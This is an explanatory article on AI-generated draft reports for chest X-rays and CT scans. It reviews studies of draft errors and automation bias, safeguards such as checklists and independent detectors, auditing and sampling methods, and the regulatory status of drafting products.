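Northwestern's researchers also tested software that searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces needing urgent attention. It screened 97,651 X-rays in the background without alerting anyone. A flag was ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, although the university's announcement says the system identifies life-threatening conditions "in milliseconds". The radiologists called the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, a patient with a large pneumothorax went home after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

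The software flagged 78 X-rays, and the radiologists' final reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56. According to those reports, 33 X-rays met the criteria for an alert, and the software had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 56% to 85%).

In the nine cases the software missed, the model's drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists reported one in each case, although they described all but one as small, suspected or uncertain. These could be nine false denials that radiologists caught, but only some radiologists had access to the drafts, and the published counts don't show whether the radiologist used a draft in any of the nine cases.

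If a radiologist signed a false denial unchanged, the study would count it as correct, because the final reports served as the reference standard.

### Five radiologists with and without drafts

A study in the journal *Radiology* came closer to measuring whether drafts help radiologists find disease. MedImaging's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* (2025) describes its design. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays from a public collection in two sessions, one without drafts and one with them. Average reading time was 34.2 seconds without drafts and 19.8 seconds with them. The researchers also measured the accuracy of the reports on 258 of the X-rays:

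| Measure | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for pleural lesions | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Range of sensitivity among the five radiologists | 54.2–80.7% | 71.1–80.8% |
| Range of specificity among the five radiologists | 84.9–93.4% | 85.2–87.3% |

The drafts prompted radiologists to report findings they would otherwise have missed. The range of sensitivities narrowed mainly because the least sensitive reader gained at least 16.9 percentage points, while the highest sensitivity hardly changed. The range of specificities narrowed because the highest specificity fell. One radiologist reached 93.4% without drafts, but nobody exceeded 87.3% with them, so that radiologist's false alarm rate must have risen from 6.6% to at least 12.7%. Both good advice and automation bias can make readers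 more alike, and these ranges don't distinguish between them.

Part of the improvement could also come from practice, since the radiologists read the X-rays twice.

An average gain in sensitivity can even hide harm to the findings that drafts leave out. In this invented example, 100 X-rays show a pleural effusion, and the drafts report 85 of them:

| Effusions found by the radiologist | Draft reports it (85) | Draft omits it (15) | Total (100) |
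|---|---|---|---|
| Without drafts | 69 | 9 | 78 |
| With drafts | 82 | 5 | 87 |

Sensitivity rises from 78% to 87%, much as it did for pleural lesions. But in the 15 cases where the draft omits the effusion, the radiologist misses 10 instead of 6. The published averages are consistent with this pattern, but also with one in which drafts do no harm. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to publish separate results for findings the draft got right and findings it got wrong.

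### Aidoc's results for First Read

The newest and most favourable results concern First Read, an investigational product that drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Its maker, Aidoc, released them on November 30, 2026, and called the study preliminary. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that independent specialists rated reports on more than 20,000 cases using a scale adapted from RADPEER. The specialists didn't know which reports had involved First Read.

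| | CT, without | CT, with First Read | Chest X-ray, without | Chest X-ray, with First Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Aidoc says important discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. That is 20 fewer per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. These gains would be worthwhile if the drafts caused them, but the rates alone don't show whether the two groups of radiologists and patients were comparable, and Aidoc has a financial interest in the result. Aidoc (2026) had announced in June that the Food and Drug Administration had granted First Read a breakthrough designation for chest X-rays, which speeds up review but does not authorise sale.

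The results don't separate omissions from false findings. They also depend on reviewers who start from a finished report, so satisfaction of report can affect the reviewers too. If the draft omits a small nodule and the radiologist doesn't notice, a reviewer who reads the resulting report before looking at the scan may also miss the nodule, and the case would count as agreement.

### Proofreading by language models

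A hospital could have a language model check each report before the radiologist signs it. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, trained models to recognise four types of error in chest X-ray reports:

- Negation errors, such as "evidence of emphysema" in the findings and "no evidence of emphysema" in the impression.
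- Confusion of left and right.
- Wrong statements about change over time.
- Transcription errors, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion".

In RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, the best model was a version of Llama 3 that Sun and colleagues had trained for the task. It reached an average F1 of 0.780, compared with 0.538 without that training. The researchers then had this model and GPT-4 check 55,339 real reports, and both flagged the same type of error in 606 of them. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged reports, 50 for each type of error. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one confirmed it in 163. Because they reviewed only flagged reports, these figures don't show how many errors the models missed.

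None of the four types is an unreported finding, and a text-only check can't detect one that leaves no trace in the text. For example, two patients could have identical drafts that read "Right pleural effusion. Enlarged heart." when only one of them also has a pneumothorax. A program that receives only the text has to give both drafts the same verdict, so it must be wrong about one of them. A more capable language model would have the same limit, because only the images show which patient has the pneumothorax.

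The same argument applies to false findings and false denials that fit the rest of the report. In the invented draft, a text-only check could flag "Unchanged since the prior study" if it also had the patient's record. "Right lower lobe opacity" and "No pneumothorax" don't contradict anything else in the draft, so the check would have no basis for flagging them.

Some studies report that language models can detect omissions. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and co-authors in which GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors planted in 200 reports and senior radiologists caught 89.3%. The planted errors included omissions. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, based on 7,435 real reports, suggests that DeepSeek-R1 could help identify critical omissions. A text-only check can find an omission that leaves a clue, such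 as a fracture that appears in the findings but not in the impression. It can also detect that a report never answers the physician's question about a fracture, but it cannot determine whether the patient has one.

General-purpose models have mixed results even at detecting errors in the text. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* that two of these models failed at the task when given no examples.

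### Reading the image before the draft

To find silent omissions, a person or program has to check the image again. The simplest safeguard is for the radiologist to read the image and note the findings before opening the draft. Omissions in the draft then can't influence the first reading, and the draft can still add findings the radiologist overlooked. However, the radiologist might delete a correct note after reading a confident statement that the finding is absent, and a nodule missing from both the notes and the draft stays out of the report.

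None of the studies above compared this order with the usual one, so its benefit is unmeasured. It would also reduce the time that drafts save, although the radiologist would still have less to dictate.

### A required checklist

A checklist replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" The best evidence that this helps comes from machine checkers. Fox and colleagues found that rewording the open question or having checkers vote didn't usefully improve detection of omissions, but having a program list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note did. The program flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both methods missed most of the notes with omissions.

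Radiologists may not respond to a checklist the way language models do. An image also doesn't come with a transcript to list facts from, so a hospital would have to choose the items in advance, and the list wouldn't help with findings outside it. The items should start blank, because if the draft fills them in, or if they default to "normal" as in the template that Acosta and colleagues used, the radiologist can approve a false denial without looking.

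Time is the main obstacle. Checking 15 items at two seconds each would take 30 seconds, which is slightly more time than the drafts saved at Northwestern and about twice what they saved in the five-reader study. A short list of urgent findings would be easier to keep using.

### A second, independent detector

*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a separate program that checks a report against the image. An image classifier scores nine findings, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. If a finding scores at least 0.6 but the report denies it or doesn't mention it, RAD-LINTER flags a possible omission. If a finding scores 0.2 or less but the report states it, RAD-LINTER flags a possible false finding.

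Cheng and colleagues tested whether checkers could compare a report with a set of scores. They paired each of two reports with each of two sets of scores, so that two pairs agreed and two conflicted. A checker that used only the report or only the scores could get just half of the pairs right. RAD-LINTER, which uses a language model, judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that used keywords and simple rules. The two did about equally well on omissions, and RAD-LINTER was better mainly at interpreting the wording of findings.

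It is therefore fairly easy to find omissions by comparing a report with reliable scores. Getting reliable scores is harder, and this test didn't examine that step. The test counted a flag as correct whenever the report and the scores conflicted, even if the classifier was wrong about the image.

Software for detecting pulmonary embolism gives an idea of how such a detector might perform. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that Aidoc's software agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 CT scans at Northwell Health and disagreed on about 715. AuntMinnie's earlier account of the work, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, says the software was right in 23% of the disagreements. At that rate, reviewing all 715 would correct about 160 reports, some with a missed embolism and perhaps some with a false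 one. The radiologists had already seen the software's results, so the two readings weren't independent. Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal an embolism that both missed.

A second detector can also miss much of what radiologists miss. Imaging Technology News (2026) describes a test of a program called qXR-LN on old chest X-rays of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. The original reports mentioned no nodule, and the program detected one in 26.7% of the X-rays. Some of the cancers may not have been visible yet. The detection rate also has to be weighed against false alarms, which take up radiologists' time and, if too frequent, would lead them to ignore the flags.

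The detector should work from the image and differ from the model that wrote the draft. Northwestern's pneumothorax software instead searches the model's own drafts, so it raised no alert when a draft reported no pneumothorax in a patient who had a significant one.

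## Auditing draft reports in a working radiology service

Some errors in drafts will reach the signed report whatever safeguards a service uses, and the radiologist who signed it is unlikely to notice them later. A service has to audit its reports to find out how many there are. Radiology departments already audit human-written reports through scored peer review, discrepancy meetings and peer learning. Each of these methods needs some changes when a model writes the first draft.

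### Adapting existing audits

RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), is one form of scored peer review. The ACR gives each group statistics for its physicians and totals for all participants. It sets no minimum number of reviews.

Scores allow comparisons over time, but they have worked poorly in reviews of human radiologists. In ACR's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*, the radiologist Shlomit Goldberg-Stein says that nearly 20 years of use have not shown scored review to be a valid measure of radiologists' performance or to have a meaningful effect on it. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* adds that scoring leads to under-reporting of errors and very rarely identifies a poor performer.

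Radiologists may be more candid about software than about colleagues, so scoring could work better for drafts. But a score for the signed report combines the work of the model and the radiologist. The signed report may score well because the radiologist corrected a dangerous draft, or badly because the radiologist added an error to a correct one. The reviewer should therefore read the image first, then mark the findings in the draft and the signed report separately.

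At a discrepancy meeting, radiologists discuss cases in which a report may have been wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a British consultation draft, asks each department to hold at least six meetings a year and recommends at least 45 minutes of discussion at each. Departments remove all names from the cases, give no scores and make no recordings.

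These meetings can show how an error happened, including whether the software's layout or the workload contributed. They can't give an error rate, because a case is discussed only after someone notices the problem. If a finding is missing from both the draft and the signed report, the omission may never be discussed.

The Royal College's draft document lists types of AI event, such as a miss, a false positive, a wrong decision to override the software, and automation bias. The document does not yet cover generative AI, and its list suits detection software better than AI-generated draft reports. "AI miss" would cover both reports that wrongly deny a finding and reports that don't mention it, and "AI false positive" would cover both fabricated and misread findings, so a service should also record which of these occurred.

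Drafts would also produce far too many cases for the meeting to discuss. The Royal College defines a near miss as an error that someone corrects before it reaches the patient, so every error a radiologist corrects in a draft is a near miss. A service that corrected one draft in 20 would have 500 near misses in 10,000 studies. The meeting's organiser would have to look for patterns, such as repeated false denials of pneumothorax, and present one or two examples of each.

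Peer learning replaces grades with feedback and group discussion. *Peer learning in emergency radiology* (2022) describes a division that used earlier imaging to identify cases and discussed 5 to 15 of them at each bimonthly videoconference. The ACR accepts peer learning in place of scored review for accreditation, provided the facility documents it each year and has a written policy that keeps it out of individual performance evaluations. Error reporting increased in departments that switched to peer learning, according to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*.

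Stored drafts could undermine that policy. A manager could use the edits to calculate how often each radiologist signs a false finding, and radiologists who expect this may stop reporting errors. Removing radiologists' names from the data on the model's performance would reduce the risk. Discussing the model's errors at the meeting does not correct the model, so someone has to send them to the developer. The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to report significant AI errors to the vendor and the hospital's clinical safety officer. It also suggests considering the Yellow Card scheme, through which the UK regulator collects reports of problems with medical products.

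### What to store

If a service keeps only the signed report, an auditor can't tell which errors began with the model. The service should store:

| Item | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The draft exactly as the model wrote it | Which errors the model made, including those the radiologist corrected |
| The signed report and any addenda | Which errors reached the referring physician |
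| The edits, with times, and when the radiologist opened the draft | Whether the radiologist could have read the image first, and what changed afterwards |
| The model's version, instructions and settings | Whether a change in errors followed a change in the software |
| The images, earlier studies and clinical text the model received | Whether a comparison had a basis, or the software skipped the relevant CT slice |
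| Studies for which the draft was late or missing | Whether the audit leaves out the cases the software found hardest |

Professional guidance already covers some of this. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* advises practices to keep an inventory of their AI tools, with versions and intended uses. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the record of an AI event to include the tool's output and whether the radiologist agreed with it, overrode it or never saw it.

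A radiologist's edits show what changed but not why. If a draft correctly mentions a healed rib fracture and the radiologist deletes it as unimportant, a program that compares the draft with the final report may count the fracture as a false finding. Whenever a radiologist deletes an abnormality, the reporting software could ask whether it was wrong, unimportant or a matter of style. This would take time, so a service might ask about only a random sample of deletions.

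The contract should also require the vendor to keep old versions of the model available. Testing why an error happened requires running the model again, and a newer version may not make the same error.

### Comparing every draft with the signed report

Radiologists can't re-read every study, but a program can compare every draft with its signed report. In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Hall (2026) interviewed Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, about a similar approach. Kottler's company also develops drafting software. She proposes that a language model extract the findings from the radiologist's report and compare them with the AI's output. Radiologists would then review some cases where the two agree and some where they disagree, and the service would extrapolate from those reviews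 to all its cases. Kottler considers this practical even for private practices.

Without the radiologists' reviews, the comparison measures only agreement (concordance), which is a poor guide to accuracy when the radiologist starts from the model's text. If radiologists signed every draft without looking at the images, concordance would be 100%.

Concordance can also change over time for reasons that are hard to tell apart. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first but 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software or checked it less carefully. A service could have experts review positive results that radiologists accepted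 in each year. If more of the later ones were false, careless checking would be the more likely explanation.

A service that uses a language model to score reports should keep the same model throughout an audit and have radiologists check a sample of the model's decisions.

### A precedent from Northwell Health

Northwell Health monitored Aidoc's pulmonary embolism software from September 2021 to February 2023. The software flags embolisms and does not write reports, but most of the monitoring process would also work for draft reports. According to AuntMinnie, radiologists had to fill in a yes-or-no field in each report to record whether the scan showed an embolism. A text-analysis program checked that field against the rest of the report, and staff resolved any conflict by hand. Expert radiologists then judged the scans on which the original radiologist and Aidoc's software disagreed, and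 the service corrected reports where necessary.

A service that uses drafts could require similar fields for a few urgent findings. These would be easier to compare than free text, as long as the model doesn't fill them in.

The programme covered 32,501 scans, of which about 715 produced a disagreement. According to Iversen, the published study found that the software was right in 11.3% of disagreements, about half the 23% in the earlier conference results. Reviewing them would therefore correct about 80 reports, not 160. The published percentages also allow an estimate of how many errors there were of each kind:

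| Disagreement | Scans | Software was right | Errors in radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the software found an embolism | About 180 | 14.4% | About 26 unreported embolisms |
| Only the radiologist found an embolism | About 535 | 10.2% | About 55 false findings |

The radiologists' published sensitivity of 99.2% matches about 26 omissions among roughly 3,200 confirmed embolisms, so the calculation seems to count an embolism as missed only if the software found it. On about 29,000 other scans, neither the radiologist nor the software reported an embolism. If 0.5% of those scans showed one, the radiologists missed about 145 more, and their sensitivity was about 95%.

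When two readings are independent, their disagreements give a rough estimate of how many findings both missed. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared embolism software with radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients. Of 717 patients with an embolism, the software missed 23, the radiologists missed 60, and both found the other 634. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about two more (23 × 60 ÷ 634). The true number is probably higher, because small clots are hard for both software and radiologists to detect. The formula doesn't work for edited drafts, because a radiologist who has seen the model's draft isn't reading independently. It could give a low estimate if radiologists recorded their findings before opening the draft.

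### How many studies to review

Suppose a service has 10,000 studies, and the draft and signed report disagree in 2% of them. In 1% of the other 9,800, a significant finding is missing from both. If the service reviews only the 200 disagreements, it will find none of these 98 omissions.

Reviewing both groups solves this problem, but the service has to weight the results by the size of each group. In this invented example, reviewers check half of the disagreements and one in 20 of the other studies:

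| Draft and signed report | Studies | Reviewed | Omissions found in signed reports | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 200 | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Agree | 9,800 | 490 | 5 | 100 |

An estimated 160 signed reports, or 1.6%, contain an omission. Without weighting, the 35 omissions that reviewers found in 590 studies would give a rate of 5.9%, which is too high because they checked a much larger share of the disagreements. The estimate of 100 is also imprecise, since five omissions in 490 studies are compatible with anything from about 30 to 230 in the whole group.

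An overall rate says little about rare, urgent findings. Suppose reviewers check *n* images that show a pneumothorax, and the drafts reported it every time. If the true omission rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 such images and no omissions, the upper bound is about 1%. A single omission would raise it to about 1.6%.

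If 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a random sample would need about 30,000 X-rays to include 300 that show one. Embolisms are about ten times as common on Northwell's scans, so a sample would need only about 3,000 scans to include 300 that show an embolism.

A service can avoid reviewing 30,000 X-rays by building an enriched sample, in which the finding is much more common than usual. The easiest way to build one is to search signed reports for "pneumothorax", but this leaves out every pneumothorax that the radiologist didn't report. Same-day CT scans, chest drain records and the results of a separate detector can help find some of those.

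Enriched samples can be used to measure recall but not precision. Suppose drafts report 90% of pneumothoraces and falsely report a pneumothorax in 2% of patients without one. If half the patients in the sample have a pneumothorax, 98% of the reported pneumothoraces are real. In routine work, where 1% of patients have one, only 31% are real. To measure precision, reviewers should check a random sample of the routine drafts that report a pneumothorax.

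These calculations apply to one version of the model. A hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays between updates would see about 100 pneumothoraces, so even if the model missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3%. Hospitals that use the same version could combine their results, but this might hide a problem at one hospital with different patients or scanners.

### Withholding unreliable drafts

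Radiologists would have fewer errors to catch if software could recognise an unreliable draft and withhold it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, might help by producing a set of alternative drafts that should contain at least one acceptable draft with a chosen probability, such as 70%. Researchers calibrate it on past cases for which they know which drafts were acceptable. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the past ones, and its value depends on how well "acceptable" is defined.

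Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) tested that definition in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. MedGemma wrote ten reports for each of 293 patients, and two radiologists judged the reports for 97 of those patients against the images. They used the CLARITY criteria, which cover 12 categories, such as pneumothorax, heart and bones. For each category, a radiologist records whether it is relevant to the patient and whether the report is correct, incorrect or missing information. A report is acceptable if it is correct in every relevant category.

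By this standard, 39.4% of MedGemma's reports were acceptable, compared with 69% of the radiologists' original reports (67 of 97). CheXbert F1, which earlier conformal methods used to define an acceptable report, did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgments (−0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Of the 14 automatic measures, GREEN had the highest correlation, at 0.70.

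The researchers then calibrated two conformal methods with CheXbert on 196 patients and tested them on the 97, aiming for a 70% chance that each set contained an acceptable report. One method, SCOPE-Gen, produced sets of about five reports and fell slightly short, at 67–68%. The other, CLM, reached 75–76%, but its sets included nearly all ten reports. When the methods were calibrated with the radiologists' judgments instead, one version of SCOPE-Gen reached 73%, but its sets averaged 8.6 reports, and CLM produced a usable set in at most six of 100 attempts.

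Neither method withholds a draft. A service could adapt either one to show no draft when the set is too large, but the study did not test this. Even a perfect filter would have withheld about six in ten of MedGemma's reports. A radiologist who received five alternatives would have to read the image to see which, if any, was acceptable.

CLARITY may be more useful as a form for human reviewers, because it records missing and incorrect information separately. A service could add columns for false denials and for abnormalities outside the 12 categories. The results come from one model and one public collection, and the 97 patients were those the radiologists had time to finish, not a random sample.

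### What regulators have authorised and require

The US Food and Drug Administration has granted breakthrough designation to three report-drafting products. The designation gives their developers more regular contact with the agency but does not authorize them to sell the products.

The first of these FDA breakthrough device designations went to Cognita CXR in March 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Cognita is a unit of Mosaic, Kottler's employer. Aidoc's First Read received one in June. Aidoc says its designation covers four life-threatening findings, but the company intends the product to cover more than 100 (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The designation therefore offers no assurance about most of the findings a First Read draft may contain.

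Harrison.ai announced the third designation in late November and said that its product, too, was investigational and had not been cleared or approved. According to the announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of devices with this designation have received marketing authorisation.

The FDA has cleared related technology for a narrower task. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September the agency cleared software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays but does not draft reports. The software uses a foundation model, a large network that developers can adapt to many tasks.

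Testing a drafting product is harder because it can mention thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and changes over time. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every finding would be infeasible. If regulators accept that, an authorisation won't include separate evidence for each finding, and hospitals will need their own counts for the ones that matter most. For now, US practices can use these products only in research that an ethics board has approved.

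South Korea's regulator approved a clinical trial of Soombit.ai's drafting software in April 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea*). It had approved the product, AIRead-CXR, by 8 April 2026, according to The Biotech Review's *Beyond the Headline*. In the study by Lim and colleagues, this model's drafts left out fewer findings than radiologists' reports but stated more false ones.

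A second Korean approval, for DEEPNOID's M4CXR, came in June. According to *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026), the company's trial compared the rate of incorrect diagnoses in drafts and in radiologists' reports. The drafts were "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, in outpatient, emergency, screening and inpatient settings. This rate can stay the same even if the kinds of error change, so a hospital still needs to count omissions and false findings separately.

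In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong result could cause. An independent body must assess such a product before sale, and the manufacturer must then monitor it and report serious incidents. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for these devices, including automatic logs and human oversight, which were to apply no earlier than August 2027. Hospitals would have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A lung nodule that both the draft and the radiologist missed may go undiscovered for longer than that, so auditors need to keep their records longer.

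Professional guidance covers more of a hospital's daily work than these authorisations do. The *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, which the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine issued in May 2026, covers local testing before use and monitoring afterwards. It includes advice on AI that the Food and Drug Administration does not regulate. The document is not law, but it cites a US judge's opinion that a medical organisation's published standards can help determine what duty a physician owed. Formal accreditation may follow, and AuntMinnie's conference report *SIIM* gives spring 2027 as the expected date for the College to approve a programme.

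### Matching the response to the error

If an error has reached a signed report, a radiologist should correct the report and tell the referring physician if it could affect the patient's care. The next steps depend on the type of error:

| Error | What the service can do | What to ask the vendor to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | Have radiologists look for it before opening the draft, or add a separate detector | Improve the image encoder, or include image slices that the software skips |
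| Selectively omitted finding | Use the same checks, and test broader instructions | Examine the training rewards, confidence thresholds and training reports |
| Unreported finding, cause unknown | Use the same checks, and keep the case for testing | Question and probe the model, with similar patients for comparison |
| False denial | Remove the model's denials of that finding from drafts | Find out whether the model had registered the finding |
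| Fabricated finding | Warn radiologists about phrases that recur without a basis in the image | Reduce the model's reliance on common wording |
| Misread finding | Use the case in peer learning, since the same feature may mislead people | Add training images that show the confusing feature |
| False finding, cause unknown | Count it without naming a cause | Rerun the model with replaced and blurred images |
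| Wrong side, size or severity | Require radiologists to confirm that detail for urgent findings | Test location and measurement separately from detection |
| Comparison without a basis | Block comparisons when the model received no earlier study | Supply earlier studies, or remove unsupported comparisons from the training reports |
| Omission shared by the draft and the signed report | Review more of the studies on which the two agree | Add the case to the test set |

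Some of these measures can start before anyone knows the cause. If an audit finds that drafts often contain "No pneumothorax" when the image shows one, the service can replace that sentence in every draft with a blank field, which the radiologist must look at the image to fill in. When the vendor supplies a new version, the service should run it on the stored images before using it with patients, and count false pneumothoraces as well as omitted ones.
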